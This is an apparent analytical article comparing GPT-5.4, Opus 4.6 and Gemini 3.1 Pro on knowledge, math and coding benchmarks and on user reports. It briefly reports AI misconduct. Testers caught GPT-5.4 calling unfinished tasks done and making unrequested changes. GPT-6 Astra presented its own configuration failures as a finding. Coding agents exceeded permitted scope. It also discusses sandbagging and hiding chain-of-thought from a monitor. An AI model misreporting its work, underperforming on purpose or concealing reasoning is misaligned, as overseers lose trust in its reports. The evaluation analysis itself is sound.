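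The test has only six problems, each worth almost 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 led Gemini by only slightly more than the value of one problem and Opus by nearly three, so its lead over Opus is much less likely to be due to chance. The repeated attempts reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky run, but they do not make up for the small number of problems.

The result also applies only to a narrow kind of work. Opus finished only about two points ahead of Step-3.5-Flash, an open-source model that few people would have considered its equal for general work. The result was a clear reason to choose GPT-5.4 for olympiad-style proofs in March, but it was of little use to somebody who needed a contract checked.

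AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, also had a clear winner. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a model loses no points for admitting that it doesn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +33, Opus 4.6 +14 and GPT-5.4 +10. With about 6,000 questions, the standard error of each score is at most 1.3 points, so Gemini's lead is too large to be due to chance.

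However, the score combines knowledge with caution. A model that gets 50% right, gets 40% wrong and declines the rest scores +10. One that gets 43% right, gets 10% wrong and declines the rest scores +33, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. A high score shows a good balance of the two qualities, but readers need the separate percentages to tell which one a model is good at.

This test also shows a weakness in Mowshowitz's method. He reported that Gemini dominated it, but the opinions he collected, mostly from people comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude, barely reflected that advantage.

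Results on research-level physics were less decisive. CritPt is a set of 71 unpublished problems written by more than 60 researchers. According to a comparison on glia.ca, Gemini scored 17.7% and Opus 12.6%, a difference of three or four problems. GPT-5.4's result came later, and Mowshowitz called it exceptionally strong.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in four tiers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest. OpenAI reported scores of 47.6% and 27.1% for the standard model.

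OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to all 290 problems in the lower tiers, along with the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Anthropic and Google had no such access, so OpenAI could have gained an unfair advantage by training on these problems.

Epoch checked for this by comparing the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with those whose solutions it did not have:

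| | OpenAI had the solutions | OpenAI did not have the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

In the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on problems where OpenAI had the solutions, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained the model on them. In Tier 4, it did much better where OpenAI had neither the problems nor the solutions. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The two Tier 4 groups had only 20 and 28 problems, so a moderate advantage from OpenAI's access could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a large one.

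A correct answer also does not always show the ability that a problem was meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch's preliminary analysis suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, which let it skip much of the intended work. Finding an obscure paper is useful in research, but it is a different skill from deriving the result.

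Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Epoch AI ran the standard GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4 and counted a problem as solved if any of the runs succeeded. It scored 38%, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro in a single run. One of the ten runs solved a problem by Bartosz Naskręcki, who had curated it for 20 years.

Epoch also keeps a collection of problems that no mathematician has solved. GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's most expensive system, solved none of them in the tests before launch. Within days, two users got it to solve one. Epoch then finished a common harness for these problems, and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the standard GPT-5.4 all solved the same problem in it. GPT-5.4 Pro had been first mainly because people had tried it first, with enough persistence and a suitable set-up.

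### Why close scores mislead

Saturation is the simplest reason. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4, a difference of less than one question out of 198. Yet most users who tried both considered GPT-5.4 a clear improvement. Artificial Analysis had already replaced three saturated tests in its index before any of the three models came out. FrontierMath has since become saturated too. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest problems.

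An average hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5.4 tied with Gemini on the Intelligence Index despite scoring 23 points lower on AA-Omniscience, one of the index's ten tests, because it made up the difference on others. An overall ranking could also have misled a programmer choosing between two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone.

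This happened again in November, when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering.

The publisher of an index also decides what goes into it, and revising it can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.4 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index at launch, but a later copy of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4 (Xhigh)* gives it 39. Revisions can also change rankings. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Fable's widely quoted lead of 66 to 61 over Astra came from an outdated version of the index, and that the two models tied at 53 on the current one.

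Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice of model. On τ²-bench Telecom, which simulates customer-service requests to a phone company, GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% at xhigh effort, the setting used in OpenAI's main results, and 64.3% with no reasoning. That gap of almost 35 points is larger than any between the three models in the table, except on the olympiad. Subscribers who keep the default settings may not be using the effort level OpenAI tested. OpenAI also noted that it ran its benchmarks in a research environment and that ChatGPT may give slightly different results.

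The harness can have a similar effect. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on a computer-use test and later raised the same model's score to 74.0%, because a new setting let it see screenshots at full resolution.

Contamination means that a model was exposed to the questions or answers before the test. Web search makes contamination harder to prevent, since an agent may find the answers online. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, OpenAI blocked sites that contained the answers. It used a longer blocklist for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2 and tested the two at different times. It acknowledged that the scores therefore also reflected changes in its search system and the internet.

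Some benchmarks are faulty. Epoch reviews other organisations' benchmarks, and in October Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the results for eight of them in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch verified one, found three flawed and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

Finally, a company can aim its training at what it measures. Mowshowitz suspected OpenAI of doing this with its internal tests, and OpenAI's safety results illustrate why this worried him. GPT-5.4 scored so close to perfect on one test of whether it refuses to produce forbidden content that he asked what the point was. Another user, Wyatt Walls, pointed out that such tests use prompts that got past earlier models. OpenAI's o1 model had scored 99% on a similar test, and people quickly found new ways around its restrictions. A near-perfect score meant that OpenAI had fixed the known problems, which is useful but is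 little evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

### More useful, but not more dangerous

Mowshowitz found it puzzling that GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's risk tests, although users found GPT-5.4 much more helpful. Benchmark scores also help explain this difference.

Epoch AI's index supports his suggestion that GPT-5.4 was basically GPT-5.3-Codex in a more general form. GPT-5.2 scores 153.8, GPT-5.3-Codex 155.9 and GPT-5.4 156.2, so GPT-5.3-Codex already had 2.1 of the 2.4 points that GPT-5.4 gained over GPT-5.2.

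But a change of packaging cannot explain GPT-5.4's result on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 on it, and GPT-5.4 did much better than both. This fits OpenAI's focus on office work and Mowshowitz's idea of tuning for common tasks, although such tuning need not count against the model for people who do those tasks, such as accountants who use spreadsheets.

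Together, these two explanations account for most of the puzzle. GPT-5.4's programming ability came from a model that had already undergone the same risk tests, and its new office skills would not help much with a cyberattack.

Deliberate underperformance, the other explanation he considered, is harder to rule out. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.4 could control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, to hide something from a monitor. The model was bad at this, which OpenAI took as a good sign for safety. If a model cannot disguise its reasoning, that reasoning would probably show that it was failing a test on purpose. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because he expected such tests to miss a model that really wanted to fake its reasoning at key moments. Still, the other two explanations account for the scores without this one.

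### Two tests of the argument in November 2026

Two studies published in November make it possible to check Mowshowitz's argument on newer models. Both compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, which are roughly tied on Epoch's index. Each found a large difference, but in opposite directions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models answer easy questions. The team, at Google, wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related ones. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. For each group, four people tried one of the questions with only pen and paper, and the team kept the group only if at least three got it right.

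Eighteen models answered every question six times. On the usual score, the share of individual answers that are correct, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%, which makes the benchmark look saturated. The team also calculated a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score.

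Small differences in ordinary accuracy turned into large differences in consistency:

| Model, at the highest effort tested | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If Astra's mistakes had been random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been 0.978 to the power of 16, or about 70%. It did much better than that because it failed the same few questions almost every time and nearly always got the others right. Such a model is easier to work with than one that fails unpredictably, because users can learn and avoid its weak spots.

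Signs of this problem were already visible when GPT-5.4 came out. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard questions about images, it answered 23% of the questions correctly at least once in five tries, but only 8% all five times. Both figures were records.

Kelly and colleagues found that Astra led Fable, but the lead depends partly on the settings. At low effort, Astra's consistency score fell by 18 to 20 points, which would put it at about Fable's score at maximum effort. Fable also lost 2.5 points because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Vision accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so the result matters less to someone who works only with text. On the reasoning and language questions, Astra led by less than six points, and there were only 18 groups of these questions.

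How the questions were chosen may also have affected the ranking. The team kept only questions that at least one model in a small panel, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, had got wrong. Choosing questions this way can make a benchmark harder for models related to those on the panel than for other models. The panel included models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which should limit this effect.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) took the opposite approach and graded a small amount of realistic work by hand. Six models did tasks that Epoch's staff do, and graders held the work to the standard Epoch sets for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2. No model fully met the standard on any task.

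An earlier round in October shows how an index can miss such differences. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements. They did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic grader that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report could easily have missed the mistake.

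Hong and colleagues gave three reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI models could do rather than by what a human professional can do. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

The November results support Mowshowitz on the main point. Of two models with nearly the same index score, one led by about 17 points on one kind of work and the other by 19 points on another. An overall ranking would have been little help to someone who needed either kind. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were nearly tied in March, but there were differences just as large between them on the olympiad and AA-Omniscience.

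But he was too pessimistic in saying that there was no alternative to personal impressions. Epoch listed what a good result would include, gave several models the same tasks and graded the output against the list. This takes longer than reading a leaderboard, and 11 tasks from one research group cannot settle which model is best for a law firm. But an organisation can use the same method to find out which model is good enough for its own work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

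## Which was best at coding?

The media and software company Every tested GPT-5.4 for a week before its release. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper and Parrott (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 won every planning test, wrote code that was easier to review than its predecessor's and ran about twice as fast as Opus. Kieran Klaassen, Every's most committed Claude Code user, began using GPT-5.4 daily but "wouldn't say GPT-5.4 is the best model out there".

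Later tests partly support his caution. GPT-5.4 did best of the three on most independent tests of changing existing code, but its lead over Opus 4.6 depended on the harness. Many users preferred Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for designing interfaces.

Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), the longer web version of the review, reports that GPT-5.4's plans were technically precise and took into account the people who would use the product, which earlier OpenAI coding models had tended to neglect. Its code reviews went deeper than those of GPT-5.3-Codex. Naveen Naidu, another tester, used it more often than GPT-5.3-Codex but did not find it dramatically better at raw coding. He liked being able to follow its thinking, notice when it was drifting and steer it back. The testers also caught it making unrequested changes and calling unfinished tasks done.

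According to The Neuron, an AI newsletter, Every's developers went in one month from using Claude for 90% of their work to using it for half.

Capy, a company with its own coding agents, was less impressed by GPT-5.4's planning. Its team ran 65 sessions over two days with three pre-release versions, which may have been worse than the released model. They too found GPT-5.4 about twice as fast as Opus 4.6, measured at the 95th percentile, which reflects slow responses rather than typical ones. They liked its clean code on isolated problems but listed long-range planning and navigating large codebases among its weaknesses.

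### The scores at launch

OpenAI published two main coding scores for GPT-5.4, on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can change an existing program. Each task comes from a real bug fix or new feature in a software project. The model gets the code from before the change, a description of the problem and a list of requirements. After it edits the code, automated tests check that the problem is solved and that everything else still works. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public set has 731 tasks, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

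Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a terminal. In one example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the model must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier file must be smaller than 150 MB and correctly classify at least 62% of reviews it has not seen. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes every check.

The companies reported these scores, with the harness in brackets where known:

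| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 56.8% | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 77.3% (Codex) | 65.4% (Terminus-2) | 68.5% (Terminus-2) |

GPT-5.4 solved about seven more of the 731 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro than GPT-5.3-Codex did, and about two fewer of the 89 on Terminal-Bench, which fits what Naidu said.

The Terminal-Bench scores that put GPT-5.4 ten points ahead of Opus 4.6 are not a fair comparison. The Opus and Gemini scores come from Google's table and were measured in Terminus-2, a plain harness that gives a model a command line and no special tools. GPT-5.4 probably ran in Codex, where GPT-5.3-Codex had scored almost 13 points higher than in Terminus-2, a bigger difference than GPT-5.4's lead over Opus. Gemini also did much better in a system by TongAgents. Codesota's *TongAgents / Gemini 3.1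 Pro* lists its score there as 80.2%, higher than either OpenAI model's in the table.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI left out the best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 by having experts filter faulty problems out of an older benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. By early 2026 it could no longer separate the top models. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6%, a difference of one problem.

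Ten days before the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark. One was that many of the remaining problems were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, about 82 in all. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

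Many of the faulty problems had tests that required details missing from the description. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the model had no way of knowing to use that name, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests checked for three.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all been trained on some of the problems or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix, including line numbers, when given little more than the problem's ID.

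OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026. An automated review backed by human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

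The benchmark has at least 200 broken tasks, so GPT-5.4's seven-task gain over GPT-5.3-Codex means very little. Larger gaps are more informative because every model faces the same faulty tasks, but a model can still score higher by guessing what a badly written test expects.

### Independent tests of the same tasks

Several organisations tested the models themselves, each using the same harness for every model. Scale Labs used mini-swe-agent, a simple harness in which the model works through terminal commands. In its tests, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the ranges for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 nearly overlap.

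The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ranked the two models in the opposite order on the same benchmark. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 56.7% for Opus 4.6 and 50.5% for GPT-5.4, both in Terminus-2. GPT-5.4's score rose to 54.7% when CAIS ran it in Codex instead, still two points below Opus. Scale's gap and CAIS's gap in Terminus-2 are both too large to explain easily by chance, so the set-up must have caused much of the difference.

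Besides using a different harness, CAIS hid the project's history and blocked GitHub before running its tests, because it had noticed that agents with free use of the terminal could find the original fix in either place. If agents in Scale's runs could still reach either one, some of its scores may include copied answers.

Scale also has a private set of 276 tasks from start-ups' own code, which the models are much less likely to have seen in training. According to Morph, a software vendor that quotes these results, GPT-5.4 came fourth on the private set with 43.4%, 15.7 points lower than on the public one. Opus 4.6 came second, and its score fell by less than nine points. The margins of error are wider on this smaller set, but GPT-5.4's larger drop means the public scores may overstate how well it would do on a company's private code.

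In Vals AI's Terminal-Bench tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each scored 58.4%. Gemini's lead is equivalent to eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks, which suggests it was better at these tasks but could still be luck.

In Vals's tests, GPT-5.4 averaged about 17 minutes per task, Opus 15 and Gemini nine. Every and Capy had found GPT-5.4 twice as fast as Opus, but Vals ran it at xhigh effort, which probably explains much of the difference.

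Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests whether a model can answer difficult questions about a codebase. In the mini-swe-agent harness, GPT-5.4 scored 36.3, Opus 30 and Gemini 13.5. Scale also tested two of the models in their makers' own harnesses, which is how most programmers used them. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and Opus scored 33.3 in Claude Code. Scale ranked these two results joint second despite the gap.

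The largest gap appeared on DeepSWE, a benchmark by Datacurve. Its 113 tasks require much bigger changes than those in SWE-Bench Pro, with reference solutions averaging 668 lines. One task is to add configuration files to a tool for building command-line programs. Datacurve had the tasks written from scratch, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. According to Epoch AI, each model attempts the full set four times without internet access, and hand-written checks test what the program does rather than how the model wrote it.

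GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort solved 56% of the DeepSWE tasks, while Opus 4.6 at max effort solved 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10%. The margins of error were at most four points, so chance does not explain the order. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the pass rates and the order of the models stayed close to the original after Datacurve revised the scoring in June.

| Test | Harness | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
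|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, run by Scale Labs | mini-swe-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% | 46.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, run by CAIS | Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, run by Vals AI | Terminus-2 | 58.4% | 58.4% | 67.4% |
| SWE Atlas, questions about code | mini-swe-agent | 36.3 | 30 | 13.5 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 56% | 28% | 10% |

GPT-5.4 beat Opus in all three mini-swe-agent tests in the table but in neither of the Terminus-2 tests. CAIS found that GPT models consistently did worse in Terminus-2 than in Codex, so the Terminus-2 results probably understate what GPT-5.4 could do for a Codex user. Terminus-2 can't explain GPT-5.4's loss to Opus on the private set, though, because that test used mini-swe-agent.

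The ranking of later models also depended on the harness. *SWE-Nexus* (October 2026) tested 12 models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.5 tied for first in Cline with 31.2%. A programmer choosing a model in March needed to know how it performed in the harness they planned to use.

Gemini's results varied most. It led on Terminal-Bench but came last by a wide margin on DeepSWE, so it may have been much better at short jobs in a terminal than at large changes to a project. Few GPT-5.4 reviewers discussed Gemini's coding in enough detail to confirm this.

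### Cleaner code that failed more tests

SlopCodeBench measures whether a model's code passes tests and how easy it is for people to read and change. A model writes a program and then extends its own code in stages as new requirements arrive, so poor early decisions cause trouble later. The benchmark has 20 problems with 93 stages in total. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex both ran in Codex at high effort with the same prompt.

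| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 66% | 63% |
| Core tests passed | 69% | 64% |
| Average complexity of a function | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Duplicated lines per 1,000 | 116 | 86 |
| Minutes per stage | 46 | 32 |

The complexity figure is the number of separate paths through a function, a named block of code that does one job. Every "if" adds a path, and functions with many paths are hard to understand and test. GPT-5.4 reduced the average by about a third. In one program, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a single 108-line function to load and check a set of rules. GPT-5.4 split the work into several short functions and added a useful check that the older model had left out.

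It sometimes took this too far. The number of functions that only called another function more than doubled, and the number of classes (larger units for organising code) rose by 53%.

After the first stage of each problem, GPT-5.4 passed 78.5% of the tests, almost as many as GPT-5.3-Codex (79.7%). Its mistakes then carried over into later stages. Opus 4.6 also produced more correct code than GPT-5.4 on this benchmark.

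The results suggest that OpenAI had made the model's code better organised but no more likely to be correct. The improvement in quality is the firmer finding. Three percentage points is a small difference on 20 problems, and the GPT-5.4 runs also used a newer version of Codex. Shorter functions make errors easier to find for programmers who read code before accepting it, which agrees with Every's remark that the code was easier to review. People who ran the code without reading it benefited little from the neater layout, which may have made them trust the code too much.

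### What programmers preferred each model for

Most of the relevant comments in Mowshowitz's collection rated GPT-5.4 as equal to or better than Opus 4.6 for backend code, the part of a program that users don't see, such as the database and the server. One user called GPT-5.4 great at coding, "especially backend". Ben Schulz, who uses code to check theories of dark matter, rated the two equal for his work. Eleanor Berger thought GPT-5.4 made better choices in its solutions than any model she had seen, and saw no reason to keep using Claude for coding.

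Jeffrey Ohl disagreed. Even at the highest effort, he found GPT-5.4's output in Codex too wordy and full of slop compared with Claude Code's. Petr Baudis complained that GPT-5.4 added unexpected complexity and abstractions, which sounds like the surplus functions and classes on SlopCodeBench.

These users described a much smaller gap between the models than on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.4 solved twice as many tasks as Opus. One likely reason is that models work alone on DeepSWE, whereas programmers correct them as they go. Several users found that GPT-5.4 took their requests too literally, a problem that would show up much less on a benchmark with carefully written instructions.

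Conrad Barski considered finding faults in code GPT-5.4's greatest strength. When he gave it a codebase with vague, general problems, it would think the code over and slowly narrow down the cause, much as a person would. The SWE Atlas results support his view, since finding a fault depends on understanding how the code works. Capy's complaint about large codebases is evidence against it, but Capy tested only early versions for two days.

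**Code review.** GPT-5.4 was a more thorough reviewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Every. A user called lennx preferred Codex for reviews, though he found GPT-5.4 much worse than Claude at following a project's existing style. He said the new model hadn't changed this preference, so OpenAI's advantage in reviewing may predate GPT-5.4. None of the benchmarks above tests reviewing directly.

**Interface design.** Even fans of GPT-5.4 such as Matt Shumer thought that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more tasteful interfaces. OpenAI, by contrast, said GPT-5.4 excelled at complex front-end work and gave "noticeably more aesthetic and more functional results" than any model it had launched before.

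OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 only with its own earlier models, so the new model could have improved and still been behind its rivals. The demonstrations emphasised function as well as looks. In one, GPT-5.4 built a theme-park game from a single prompt, then played it in a browser to check that visitors walked along the paths and queued for the rides. Such testing can catch a broken button but is less helpful for spotting an ugly layout.

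The Neuron described cruder mistakes. GPT-5.4 sometimes put text from its instructions into the interface, and it added unnecessary privacy checkboxes to a demo site. SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE grade what the code does, not how a page looks, so Shumer's complaint is compatible with GPT-5.4's high scores. A web designer had good reason to give his complaint more weight than the scores.

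## Which was best at working out what users meant?

Most users who compared the two thought Claude Opus 4.6 was better than GPT-5.4 at working out what they wanted from a short or incomplete request. A few found GPT-5.4 very good at it, and hardly anyone discussed Gemini 3.1 Pro in this respect. A 2026 study tested all three models on incomplete instructions, but it measured whether they noticed a gap and asked about it, not whether they could guess correctly without asking, which was what users argued about.

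### Following instructions and inferring intent

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model to "delete old documents to free up space." A model that follows the words exactly deletes the oldest, largest files. This is ideal if the user has already moved everything worth keeping, but if the folder still holds the only copy of a thesis, the model destroys it.

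Before deleting anything, a model that infers intent checks for current projects and files without a backup, and leaves them alone on the assumption that nobody wants to lose them. This saves a user's thesis, but a user who wanted everything deleted finds half the files still there and has to work out why.

The model can also ask. This is safest, but it interrupts the user, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask.

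### Lambert's comparison

Nathan Lambert, who used GPT-5.4 and Claude heavily for small software projects, data analysis and research, wrote in Interconnects that Claude had "an excellent model for your intent" in some domains, while GPT-5.4 "just does what you say to do". He described OpenAI's models in Codex as "meticulous, slightly cold, but deeply mechanical", which he thought made them well suited to long, specific task lists.

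He treated these as two ideas of what makes a good agent. He expected Claude to appeal to newcomers and GPT-5.4 to people who coordinate many agents at once. This seems right, because someone who hands out twenty tasks needs to predict what each agent will do, which is harder when a model reinterprets its instructions.

Despite GPT-5.4's precision, both models often dropped tasks when Lambert put several in one message, unless he used planning mode, in which the model drafts a plan before it acts. Sometimes a model seemed to return to an earlier problem and ignore the latest ones. He liked to queue extra messages while a model was working, but found this risky for all but the simplest jobs.

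Lambert could not tell whether the models or their harnesses caused the dropped tasks. For Claude, the model was probably at least part of the cause. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it said that previous models had sometimes "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely". A commenter on Lambert's review, writing in the voice of an AI agent, described a possible remedy. The agent's user had stopped sending long lists and now put each task on a separate card.

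Lambert credited GPT-5.4 with better speed, usage limits and handling of long sessions. He still typed "claude" into his terminal at the start of the day, because he enjoyed Claude a bit more in ways he thought benchmarks would never show. His habit is better evidence of which model he liked than of which one understood him better.

### Too literal and too expansive

Petr Baudis made a more direct comparison, using GPT-5.4 and Claude side by side on ordinary engineering work. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says GPT-5.4 tended to misread obvious requests and skip steps that he clearly wanted but had not spelled out, while Claude inferred those steps. GPT-5.4 also added complexity that he had not expected from his prompt.

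Both complaints concern the limits of a request, though they sound contradictory. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug in a login page. The programmer expects it to run the tests afterwards and leave the rest of the login system alone, but mentions neither. A model with a poor sense of what the programmer wants can skip the tests and rewrite the system in the same session. Shipper and Parrott saw something close to the second mistake when GPT-5.4 tried to redesign a whole login system without being asked.

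*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on maintenance jobs such as deleting old branches of a codebase. The researchers kept each job the same and varied how clearly the instruction identified the thing to change. Agents that went ahead did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time when given an exact name, but 9% of the time when given a vague phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one". With the vague phrase, they touched a wrong object in 75% of cases, up from 10%, and went beyond the permitted scope in 87%, up from 31%.

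Ji and colleagues showed that a single missing detail can make an agent both fail to do what the user wanted and do more than the user asked. They tested other models, so their figures don't show how often GPT-5.4 made these mistakes.

### Reports in GPT-5.4's favour

Conrad Barski, unlike Baudis, found that GPT-5.4 quickly notices an error in his query and "will smartly infer your intent". He once gave it little more than a link to a forum post about new software for a handheld games console. The model converted the installation script from Windows to Linux, prepared a memory card, asked him to connect the console by cable and talked him through the rest.

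Simon Smith said "It gets my intent" after asking GPT-5.4 to edit his writing without changing his style. He found Opus 4.6 harder to restrain on the same request. He wanted the instruction followed closely, so a literal model had an advantage.

Barski may also have been describing a different skill from the one Baudis found lacking. A model can detect an error in a query because the mistaken part clashes with the rest, but nothing in the query points to a step that the user never mentioned, so the model has to infer it from what people usually expect. Barski compared GPT-5.4 with earlier models in general and did not say that it beat Claude.

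Mowshowitz presented the question as open, but the comments he collected lean towards Claude. Besides Baudis, three users said that Claude was better at understanding intent. One of them, Uri Gil, wrote that GPT-5.4 required "a phd in prompting", whereas Opus understood a short sentence. Another user, papaya, called GPT-5.4 "stupid" at reading intent despite having switched completely from Claude Code to Codex, so loyalty to Anthropic is unlikely to explain the complaint.

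### What happened when instructions had gaps

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested all three models in one harness on 300 tasks. Half were programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half were questions a model had to answer by querying a database. The Scale AI team made three to five pieces of information in each task missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One question asked about "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another asked for statistics on schools in northern California but named schools in the south.

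Many of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. It could then ask questions of a simulated colleague, a second language model that supplied a missing detail only if asked about it specifically. The table counts a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | |
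| Solved with full information | 90.7% | 88.7% | 86.0% |
| Solved when it had to ask | 39.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Gaps it resolved by asking | 61.2% | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| Questions that were relevant | 54.3% | 35.6% | 54.3% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | |
| Solved with full information | 69.1% | 84.7% | 67.3% |
| Solved when it had to ask | 9.4% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Gaps it resolved by asking | 34.6% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
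| Questions that were relevant | 26.3% | 47.5% | 52.3% |

On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 was nearly as capable as Opus when it had all the information, but it solved fewer than half as many tasks when it had to ask for what was missing. Its questions were sensible, but it asked too few. All three models did badly on the programming tasks, and the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 was about 12 tasks out of 150.

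Trinh and colleagues combined the last two measures into a score called Ask-F1. If *R* is the share of gaps resolved and *P* the share of relevant questions, the score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model can't get a high score by asking about everything. One that asks fifty questions, 8% of them relevant, and resolves 80% of the gaps scores only 14.5%. Opus led on the database tasks with 57.5%, ahead of Gemini (44.5%) and GPT-5.4 (32.1%). On programming it came last with 29.9%, behind Gemini (41.1%) and GPT-5.4 (35.6%), because so many of its questions were irrelevant.

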